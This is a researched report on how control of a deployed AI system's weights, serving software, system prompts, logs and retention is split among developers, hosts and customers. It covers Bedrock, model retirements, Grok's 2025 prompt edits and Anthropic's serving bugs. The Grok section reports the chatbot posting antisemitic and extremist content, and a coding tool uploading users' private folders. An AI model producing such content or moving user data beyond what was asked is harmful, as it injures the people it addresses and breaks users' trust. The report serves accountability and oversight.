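# Who controls the parts of a deployed AI system: model weights, inference software, prompts, logs and retention policy

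## The parts of a deployed AI system and who can hold them

A deployed AI system is an AI model in use, together with the software, instructions, records and rules around it. In a chat assistant built on a large language model, five parts matter most. The weights are the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Inference software loads the weights and produces answers. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the company running the service, or one building on it, puts before each user's message. A log is a stored record of prompts, answers, actions taken with tools, or data about any of these. A retention policy sets which logs to keep, how long to keep them, who holds them and who may read them.

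One company can hold all five parts, but several companies often share the work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents, mostly news articles, press releases and company blogs, dating from November 2022 to October 2026. It maps about 9,700 organisations linked by flows of models, data, computing power, money and staff. Because it relies on public documents, the map leaves out private contracts, in which companies often settle who stores what and who may look at it.

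This division of control matters most when something goes wrong. If a company's assistant misleads people, the company may have a record of the conversation but no access to the model, and the developer that trained the model may never have seen the conversation.

### One request to a bank's assistant

Suppose an account holder opens her bank's app and asks the chat assistant why a shop abroad declined her card. The bank is invented, but real ones work in much the same way. The AI company Anthropic reports that the bank N26 uses Anthropic's Claude models in customer service through Amazon Bedrock. The Stack reports that another bank, bunq, relies on Bedrock for its assistant, Finn. Bedrock is a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, that runs AI models, including other companies', for paying customers. In this arrangement, Anthropic is the developer, the organisation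 that trained the model; AWS is the host, whose computers run the weights; and the bank is the customer. EU law uses the terms "provider" and "deployer", with its own definitions.

The question goes first to the bank's software, which adds the system prompt before it. The prompt might tell the model to discuss only accounts and cards, to give no investment advice, and to transfer anyone reporting fraud to a member of staff. The software probably also adds the card's recent transactions from the bank's database. The bank wrote these instructions and can change them within hours.

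The whole bundle then goes to AWS, where the inference software processes it. The software sends the request to a particular machine (routing), does the arithmetic at a chosen numerical precision, and picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities according to its sampling settings. Any of these choices can change an answer even if the weights stay the same. AWS runs this software, according to *Data protection*, a page of its Bedrock documentation. It keeps a separate account for each model developer in each AWS region. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the developer's inference and training software into that account, which the Bedrock team owns and which developers, including Anthropic, cannot access.

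The software loads the weights on the same machines. The weights are files, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* therefore recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, keeping them on secure servers and off local devices, and restricting access by role. In this arrangement, Anthropic has the original weights, AWS has a copy, and the bank has neither.

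After the app receives an answer, up to three records of the exchange may remain. The bank's own systems write one; bunq, for instance, sends system logs and event data to its monitoring tools. Bedrock can create a fuller record by copying the complete request and response into storage in the bank's own AWS account. AWS leaves this feature off by default, so a bank that never switches it on has only what its own app saved.

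The remaining record is the host's, and what it contains depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting called "none", under which AWS writes no prompts or answers to durable storage. This is zero data retention, a promise not to store content after processing the request, subject to stated exceptions. The setting is available for Claude Opus 4.8, and for such a model AWS retains nothing even if the bank has chosen a looser setting. As of October 2026, it was not available for Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. For those two models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access, though Anthropic receives no copy.

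### Custody, the power to change and the ability to see

This example involves three kinds of control. Custody is physical or legal possession of a part. The power to change is the ability to replace or alter it. Sight is the ability to inspect the part or what it did.

With Claude Opus 4.8 and the bank's logging switched on, AWS has custody of the weights of the model that answers the bank's account holders. Anthropic decides when to release a changed version, and the bank has the only stored record of the model's answers. If the assistant starts giving people the wrong reason for a declined card, the bank can prove it from its logs and try a different prompt, but it cannot examine the weights. AWS can check its machines but has no conversations to compare. Anthropic can test the model but will not know what to test for until the bank hands over a transcript.

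If the bank moves to Claude Fable 5, AWS starts storing a log, which it may read. Anthropic requires this log and decides which customers may have an exemption, but it cannot open the records itself. The bank must consent by setting its account to a mode called "aws_review", and until it does, every request to the model returns an error. AWS tells customers that "you always control your retention policy", which is true in the sense that the bank can refuse the model, but it can use the model on other terms only if Anthropic agrees.

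### Four common arrangements

The table compares Bedrock with three other ways of dividing the parts. In each case, the customer may also keep logs in its own application.

| Part | Developer's own service | Developer's model on another company's cloud | Open weights on the customer's machines | Sealed copy in the customer's isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Host has a copy; developer keeps the original | Customer, and anyone else with a copy | On machines at the customer's site, shielded from the customer |
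| Inference software | Developer | Host, often running the developer's code | Customer | At the customer's site, supplied by the developer |
| Customer's system prompt | Customer writes it; developer receives it | Customer writes it; host receives it | Customer | Customer |
| Logs of requests | Developer | Host, if it keeps any | Customer | Customer |
| Retention policy | Developer, with options for the customer | Host and customer, within the developer's conditions | Customer | Customer |

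The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that customers reach and pay for through their AWS accounts, although Anthropic operates the machines. AWS says that Bedrock processes data inside the AWS security boundary, while Claude Platform on AWS processes it outside. The audit reports and certifications that AWS offers its customers cover Bedrock but not the service that Anthropic runs. Two banks could therefore pay AWS for the same Claude model and have quite different evidence to show a regulator.

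Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download. Of the four arrangements, they give the customer the most complete control, since the developer cannot take back a copy that someone else already holds. They help outsiders less, because an auditor could download the same weights that a bank uses and still know nothing about the bank's prompt, filters or database. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) points out that the software around an open model can remain a black box to everyone except the party running it.

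In the sealed arrangement, the customer holds the model but cannot inspect it. Google sells its Gemini models this way on Google Distributed Cloud, a product that puts the hardware on the customer's premises. Google Cloud offers it either connected or air-gapped, meaning with no link to any outside network. In April 2026, StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* named financial services among a reseller's target industries. For the connected version, Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* mentions confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data unreadable to the rest of the machine even while working on it, and remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which software it is running. The Paypers explained that the shielding prevents outsiders from viewing or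 altering the customer's prompts and lets the model's owner guard the model against access or tampering. Air-gapping also weakens the developer's power to change anything, because a new version reaches the machine only if the customer lets someone bring it in.

### Why a model's name does not fix its weights

The bank would look up the model's name in its log to find out which weights answered the question about the declined card. The name of a dated version, or snapshot, identifies the weights because it always refers to the same set, but a moving name may not, because it refers to whichever version the developer currently chooses.

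OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" refers to whichever model is newest in ChatGPT, the company's chat app. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to the model behind this name on 6 August 2026, and OpenAI changed it again on 7 October. A bank that had built its assistant on "chat-latest" would have been running a different model by that evening without changing its own code. OpenAI recommends other names for products in regular use.

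A model's name doesn't always show whether it refers to a fixed version. At Anthropic, "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the latest dated snapshot of that model, such as the one from 29 September 2025, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that the company dropped dates from its names with the 4.6 generation and that each undated name since then refers to a single snapshot. A developer replying to OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* for 2026 was similarly unsure whether the planned shutdown of "gpt-4-turbo" covered only that name or also the dated version behind it.

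A fixed model name guarantees only that the weights stay the same. Anthropic warns that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) and the sampling logic can all still change. If a model's behavior changes while its name does not, the company considers such an update the most likely cause. A log that records the exact model name therefore omits part of what produced the answer.

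The history of GPT-4o shows how much users can value a particular version of a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying users protested, and the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. It restored the model only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second withdrawal, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models now offered controls for warmth and tone. The withdrawal took effect on 13 February.

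People who used GPT-4o in the app could not keep any version of it, but companies that used it through OpenAI's application programming interface (API), which lets one company's programs call another's, had access for longer. The API name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to changing versions of the model, stopped working on 17 February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled the oldest dated version, from May 2024, to shut down on 23 October. Two later versions, from August and November 2024, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

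So the dated versions gave their users at most about eleven extra months. OpenAI announced the shutdown of the last two on 14 October 2026, three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster schedule. Fine-tuned versions, which a customer has trained further on its own examples, shut down on the same day as the model they are based on. A customer may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after that date through OpenAI's sales team. Otherwise it loses its fine-tuned model, because it does not hold the weights.

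### How far each party can see, and what it can undo

The bank in the example knows AWS well because the two have a contract. It knows Anthropic mainly through public documents, and it may know nothing about the firms that supplied Anthropic with data. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this limit the accountability horizon, the point beyond which a party in a chain cannot see. The horizon varies by party and by chain, but a party typically knows those it deals with directly and perhaps those one step further on. Even this knowledge has gaps, since developers often do not know what their models are used for and customers rarely learn how a model was trained and tested.

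The idea applies to each of the five parts. *Position is Power* (2025) applies it to system prompts, where several organisations in a chain add instructions and each can see only its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) applies it to regulated firms such as banks, which may not know about a risk created upstream for three reasons. A supplier may keep quiet for commercial reasons, it may be unaware of the risk, or the risk may come from the way two suppliers' technologies interact and appear only once the firm uses the system. A list of components, such as a bill of materials, could help where a supplier has kept quiet, but it would do little about a fault that arises only when components interact.

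Cobbe and colleagues argue from how cloud services work and did not measure how much each party can see of what the others do. Visibility has improved somewhat since 2023. AWS now publishes which models require stored logs and who may read them, so a bank can learn a good deal about the arrangement between AWS and Anthropic even though it is not a party to it. But the bank cannot check for itself that Anthropic receives no copy of its conversations, and has to rely on AWS's word and on whatever the auditors checked.

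An organisation that can foresee a change may still be unable to reverse it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines "dispersed control" using a graph of models and datasets, with an arrow from each component to any other made from it. Each component belongs to a different organisation. Control over a component is dispersed if at least one possible change further up the chain, within a chosen number of arrows, would alter the component's behaviour in a way its owner could not reverse by reworking its own step.

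Suppose the bank buys a model that labels each incoming message "lost card", "stolen card" or "other", and the bank's own model receives only the label. It opens a fraud case for a stolen card and orders a replacement for a lost one. If the supplier renames "stolen card" to "theft", the bank can adjust its side and keep the system working as before. But if the supplier merges the two labels into "missing card", no adjustment by the bank can restore the distinction, because the information that separated the two cases no longer reaches it.

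One irreversible change is enough to meet the definition, so almost any customer of an outside model will meet it. The definition doesn't measure how likely such a change is or how much harm it would do. It also covers only models and datasets, not the computers, prompts and logs that make up the rest of a deployed system. Still, it describes the position of GPT-4o's users in August 2025 fairly well. They could give GPT-5 longer instructions and ask it to be warmer, and some may have got close to what they had lost. But they got the old model back only because OpenAI, which held the weights, decided to restore it. Hopkins and colleagues note that if a supplier makes no such decision, the customer's only remaining option may be to change supplier.

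## Changes to Grok's system prompt in 2025

The system prompt is the easiest part of a deployed system to change, because it is plain text. In 2025, three changes to the instructions for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused public controversy. Two of the three affected @grok, the version of the chatbot that replies publicly to posts on the social network X. xAI trained the model, ran the service and wrote the prompt, so it could change the prompt without anyone else's consent.

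### The edits of February and May

In February, Grok temporarily refused to use sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI employee had added an instruction to that effect to the prompt, and users noticed it, according to TechYes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’*. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, wrote that the employee had expected the change to help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Willison quotes this post, which has since disappeared from X, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Babuschkin added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so that users could see what it was asking Grok to do. The policy worked in this case, because users could point to the instruction itself instead of inferring it from Grok's answers.

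At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of Grok's reply bot on X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces a statement in which xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The instruction reportedly applied "even if the query is unrelated" (*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*). One X user who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a paragraph about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa.

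Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, while xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. The deletions removed part of the public record of the edit's effects.

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May, and whoever made the edit got round it, as DiResta noted in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. The company did not say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It later blamed the same edit for a reply in which Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. It is not obvious how an instruction about South Africa would do that, and without the full text outsiders could not check the explanation.

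### Why an edit takes effect at once

The software sends the system prompt to the model with every request, and the model computes its answer from the prompt and the question together. If someone replaces a sentence in the prompt, the next request includes the new sentence, and the weights don't change. Changing the weights would require more training and then copying new files to every machine that runs the model.

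*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's published prompt for its Claude chatbot, which changed within months from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to ruling out graphic content of that kind.

New weights are usually released as a new model, with a name, a release date and a round of tests, but a prompt can be changed without any of these. Neumann and colleagues observe that developers rarely report systematic tests of their prompts and appear to revise them ad hoc. A prompt edit is also the quickest way to fix a problem, and OpenAI used one in 2025 to curb GPT-4o's excessive flattery of users. But quick edits can go wrong even at careful companies, as Anthropic found with its coding tool, Claude Code.

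Reading an edit to a system prompt before approving it is a weak check, because the wording doesn't reliably predict the effect. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a study of prompts as a tool of regulation, reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about almost everything a system prompt should achieve. Some experiments found that prompts made models safer or more consistent. In others, models lost track of instructions in long conversations, or followed a low-priority instruction more reliably than a high-priority one. A reviewer would have to run the new prompt on many questions to know what it does.

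The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter xAI has signed, calls for developers to include the system prompt in a report on the model. It does not call for version numbers, a log of changes or a new evaluation when the prompt changes, so the reported prompt can be out of date within a week. US guidance from December 2025 lets federal agencies request system prompts from AI vendors, but its passage on evaluating models does not mention them.

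### xAI's remedies and the July failure

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also said it would stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and would monitor Grok around the clock to catch bad answers that its automated systems missed. The first published instructions told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. DiResta thought publication could be good, or could be "transparency theater" that would end once it embarrassed Musk.

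Within two months of these remedies, over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a line to the public prompt telling Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated code "upstream" of @grok, meaning code that handles a request before the model does. The update restored instructions that xAI had retired, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

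One of the old instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI said the update also made the bot draw on users' existing posts, even extremist ones. On 8 July, @grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed bad replies that morning, but the update ran for 16 hours in all. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that the company froze the bot's X account that evening, though people could still use Grok privately.

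xAI described the fault as "independent of the underlying language model", in the apology that KOST 103.5 quoted in *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). It did not call the update unauthorised, although Neumann and colleagues give that as the company's explanation for July. The difference matters. In May the company could blame a person who broke the rules, but in July, on its own account, the ordinary business of updating software was enough.

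During those 16 hours, the prompt on GitHub was not the one Grok was using. Willison searched the history of the published prompts and found that the line about offending people had never been in it. xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to update the public copy automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

Even that might not have been enough. According to SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, the published files are templates, so software fills in their blanks before sending anything to the model. If other code adds instructions along the way, the template on GitHub can be up to date and still incomplete. Requiring review of every edit to the template would not catch them either.

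Publishing the prompt did not establish what caused the posts either. The published line about politically incorrect claims was already in place before the worst posts, and xAI deleted it from the prompt of its "Ask Grok" function on 9 July. The timing favours the company's explanation, since the posts followed the code update by hours. But the published line and the instructions in the update may have worked together. Only xAI had everything needed to test this by running the same weights with each set of instructions alone and then with both.

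Publishing the prompt was more useful a week later, when xAI fixed a smaller problem. Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI thought when people asked for its opinion. xAI changed the prompt and posted the change on GitHub, where Willison pointed out a new line requiring answers to come "from your independent analysis". Outsiders could see what had changed and when, but they still had to trust that the running system used the published prompt.

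Asking a chatbot for its system prompt cannot replace a reliable public copy. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, would not show its prompt. Willison first thought this was a deliberate restriction, then learned that it might be a display fault. Another user did get Grok 4 Heavy to show a prompt, but Willison pointed out that it might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt by searching the web.

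The updates have since become rare. In November 2025, xAI's GitHub page showed that the company had last updated the prompts on 2 September. xAI updated them again in December, and that was still the latest update when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The published prompts then covered Grok 3 and Grok 4, while the index was assessing Grok 4.1. Because xAI copies the prompts to GitHub manually, a reader cannot tell whether the company had hardly changed them in those months or had stopped copying the changes to GitHub.

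xAI still did more than most. Of the nine companies in the index, only it and Anthropic published the system prompts of their products, and Anthropic leaves out the descriptions of the tools that Claude can use. xAI has also repeated the habit of publishing after a scandal. In July 2026 users discovered that its coding tool could upload whole folders from their computers to the company's storage, and one reported losing control of his passwords and private documents this way. Within about a day the company had disabled the feature and released the tool's entire code, according to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Musk promised to delete the uploaded files, which is something that nobody can verify by reading code.

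### When several organisations add prompts

xAI could investigate the July failure because it held the retired instructions, the current prompt and the weights. In a chain of companies, no single party may have all of these. A bank's assistant might run on instructions from the model's developer, from a software vendor that sells the chat product and from the bank itself.

*Position is Power* measured how much difference one such layer can make. The study used 50 descriptions of people, including "socialist", "Christian" and "union leader", to test six commercial models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It described the user in either the system prompt or the user's own message, and either stated the description outright or hinted at it through tastes and habits. A fifth condition gave no information about the user.

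In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each kind of user, and a separate program scored the texts for negative sentiment. The bias for a described group *j* was the gap between the harshest and the mildest version:

B(j) = max over users *i* of s(i, j) − min over users *i* of s(i, j)

Here s(i, j) is the negative-sentiment score of the text about group *j* written for user *i*. If a model's text about centrists scored 0.7 for one user and 0.1 for another, with all other users in between, the bias for centrists would be 0.6. The researchers averaged this over all the groups, then subtracted the average for user messages from the average for system prompts. A positive result means that descriptions varied more when the information was in the system prompt. These are the results when the model was told outright:

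| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The effect appeared in five of the six models and was larger in each developer's bigger model. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists maintain a status quo that "perpetuates economic inequality and worker exploitation". When the user's message gave the same information, the model wrote that centrists draw on ideas from both left and right.

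The second experiment used 40 scenarios in which the model ranked four cases for a scarce resource, such as an organ for transplant. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. In one transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the cases A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message did. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Across the scenarios, every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku moved further from its neutral-condition rankings when the system prompt named the user's group than when the user's message did.

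Some of the gap may come from an extra instruction rather than from the position of the information. The system prompt that named the user's group also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. The risk remains for a company that buys a chat product, because a vendor could easily write such an instruction with good intentions and the buyer would never see it.

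*Position is Power* argues that when a chain of prompts produces a biased answer, no organisation can determine whether its own prompt, an earlier one, or the combination caused the bias. The paper's experiments did not test a chain of prompts, so the argument rests on what each organisation can see. I expect a deployer could partly determine the cause.

The bank, for instance, can remove its own instructions and ask the same questions again. If the bias remains, the cause is in the vendor's prompt, the developer's prompt or the weights, and the bank cannot tell which. If the bias disappears, the bank's instructions contributed to it, but perhaps only in combination with a sentence in the vendor's or developer's prompt that the bank has never read.

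### Secrecy and publication

Most companies keep their prompts secret, for commercial and security reasons. A prompt can be most of what a small company has to sell, and *PROMPRINT* (Lee, Lv and Lee) cites evidence of cloned apps on real platforms that copy other developers' system prompts. Prompts may also contain configuration details that help an attacker, and a user who knows the exact wording of a safety rule may find it easier to get around.

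Prompt secrecy often fails, which weakens the security argument for it. *Prompt Governance?* reviews several studies that extracted hidden prompts with high success across different models, though others found effective defences. Where extraction succeeds, determined attackers can get the prompt while it stays hidden from ordinary users.

Users seem to accept the security risk of publishing prompts. In the survey of 109 people by Neumann, Pi and Singh, 73% agreed that publishing prompts raises valid security concerns, yet 89% wanted some transparency. Only 27% wanted the full text, 23% preferred a summary, and 55% wanted information when the system was updated. The sample was small and most respondents used AI at least weekly, so the exact percentages may not hold for the general public.

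The case for publishing system prompts is strongest for a chatbot like Grok, which answers political questions for large numbers of people and whose owner has political interests. In February 2025, because users could see the prompt, they caught an edit that favoured him. A small firm has a better claim to keeping its recipe app's prompt secret, and an auditor could read that prompt in confidence. Both the public and the auditor need proof that the text they read is the one the system used. A company could provide this proof by logging a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text) of the full assembled prompt with every request.

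## Faults in the software serving Claude, 2025 and 2026

A record of the full prompt and the exact model name leaves out the inference software. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults in that software made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers, although the weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains each fault.

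### Requests sent to the wrong servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In summer 2025 Anthropic was preparing servers for a window of one million tokens. On 5 August its routing software began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to these servers, and the answers got worse. Anthropic did not explain why servers configured for long texts did badly on short ones.

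At first the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request reached a wrong server, follow-up requests probably went there too. One person could therefore get bad responses throughout a conversation while a colleague had no problems. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message misrouted. This is far higher than the share of requests misrouted because each person sends many. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted independently, someone who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. This calculation is only approximate because sticky routing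 concentrates the errors on fewer people.

### Errors in choosing the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, favouring the more likely ones. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95, "the" 0.03 and "a" 0.015, with thousands of other tokens sharing the last 0.005. To keep out nonsense, Claude's software uses top-p sampling. It adds tokens to a shortlist, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the rest. With a threshold of 0.99, it keeps "Paris", "the" and "a", which total 0.995, and draws from those three.

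On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the servers for its own API that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely. Top-p sampling could not filter out such a token because it relies on the same probabilities. Some people who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors.

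An error in ranking tokens, also on TPUs, had the opposite effect and could remove the most likely token. Claude's models are too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread across many chips, and sorting them all takes time. Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. It was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter, but it returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes (the number of requests processed together) and some model configurations. In the example, "Paris" could disappear, leaving the software to choose between "the" and "a". Since the model computes each new token from the ones before it, one bad choice can also make later tokens worse.

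An earlier repair had hidden this error. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token even at temperature zero, the setting at which it should always pick that token. The cause was a rounding mismatch. The models computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. In a simplified example, 0.9512 rounds to 0.9531 in 16 bits. If one step records the highest probability as 0.9531 and another compares each token's 32-bit probability with that figure, even the most likely token, at 0.9512, falls short and is dropped.

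Anthropic added a workaround, then rewrote the code on 25 or 26 August 2025 (its account gives both dates) to remove the rounding problem. Believing it had fixed the root cause, the company took out the workaround, and this exposed the faulty shortcut. It later switched to an exact ranking and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Different shares on different clouds

| Fault | Anthropic's own service | Amazon Bedrock | Google Cloud's Vertex AI |
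|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers, from 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak | Less than 0.0004% of requests |
| Corrupted output, from 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September; no share published | Not affected | Not affected |
| Ranking error, from 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5 until 4 September, possibly Opus 3 until 12 September and some of Sonnet 4; no share published | Not affected | Not affected |

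Anthropic does not say why the routing figures differ so much, but it is probably because each service has its own servers and handles its own requests. The load-balancing change of 29 August seems to have applied only to Anthropic's service. The type of chip cannot explain the whole pattern, because neither TPU fault affected Google's cloud customers, even though Google makes TPUs. The faulty configuration that caused the corrupted output went only to the machines behind Anthropic's own API.

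Because Bedrock was separate, its customers avoided most of the damage, but they waited longest for the repair. Anthropic deployed the routing fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on its own platforms and Vertex AI by 16 September. The Bedrock rollout was still under way when Anthropic published its account, and FAUN.dev reports that it finished on 18 September.

Separation also limited who could investigate. AWS says developers cannot see Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers, although it now has a setting, required for certain models, that lets it share such data with the developer. Anthropic still published a misrouting rate for Bedrock, so AWS presumably gave it counts of requests without their contents.

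### Why Anthropic took weeks to find the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating in late August. Its standard tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores the final answer may not detect a fault. Anthropic's practice of releasing changes to small "canary" groups first did not catch the faults either.

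Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so together they looked like random decline. The ranking error also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change.

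Engineers also had few examples of the bad responses to examine. By default, Anthropic bars employees from reading conversations on consumer accounts unless a user consents to share one as part of feedback or designated safety staff need to read it to enforce the company's usage policy. An engineer looking for a bug can therefore read a conversation only if the user has reported it. Anthropic acknowledged that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the faults.

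Deletion can add to the difficulty. The *Data usage* page of Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives a standard retention period of 30 days for commercial users. Under that rule, Anthropic would delete a conversation from 5 August on 4 September, the day it deployed the routing fix. If a customer had zero data retention, Anthropic would have no conversations to search.

Anthropic has good reasons to keep engineers out of users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes an Anthropic tool for studying conversations without human readers, points out that people tell Claude sensitive things about themselves and their employers, and that reviewers may have to read distressing material. Customers also worry about commercial use of their conversations. In September 2026 the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said that his team at the University of Copenhagen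 had already found a genetic pattern that Anthropic had just announced as a discovery by its AI agents. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He wondered whether Anthropic's researchers had learned from his conversations. The company denied it, but he stopped using Claude, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Such a denial would be harder to believe if any engineer could open any conversation to look for bugs.

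Software like Clio could reduce the conflict. Clio uses a model to summarise conversations without private details, groups similar ones, and discards any group that comes from too few accounts. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. A similar program could count English conversations with stray Thai characters and show engineers only the total. It would be much less useful for detecting answers that were only slightly worse than usual, because the difference would not be obvious in a summary. Tamkin and colleagues also excluded business customers from their published results.

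The privacy rules probably weren't the main cause of the delay. Anthropic considered its reliance on noisy tests a more fundamental problem, and better tests would have needed no customer data. It promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, and to develop tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code's users began reporting worse results again in early March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three product changes that affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. The changes did not affect companies that called the same models directly through the API.

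The earliest fault came from a setting that Anthropic changed deliberately. Claude Code lets users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it answers. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort had given slightly weaker results and much shorter waits on most tasks. A message in the program explained the change, and most users kept the new default, but Anthropic reversed it on 7 April after complaints.

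A bug in the handling of earlier reasoning did more obvious damage. Claude Code normally sends the model its previous reasoning with each new request, so that the model has the reasons for its earlier edits. To save money and time, the service keeps recently processed conversations in a temporary store, or cache. After a long pause, a conversation drops out of the cache and has to be processed again in full. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce the cost of this by deleting old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. The software instead deleted it at every later turn, keeping only the latest block. Claude became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. The deletions also repeatedly prevented the service from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

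Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have noticed it.

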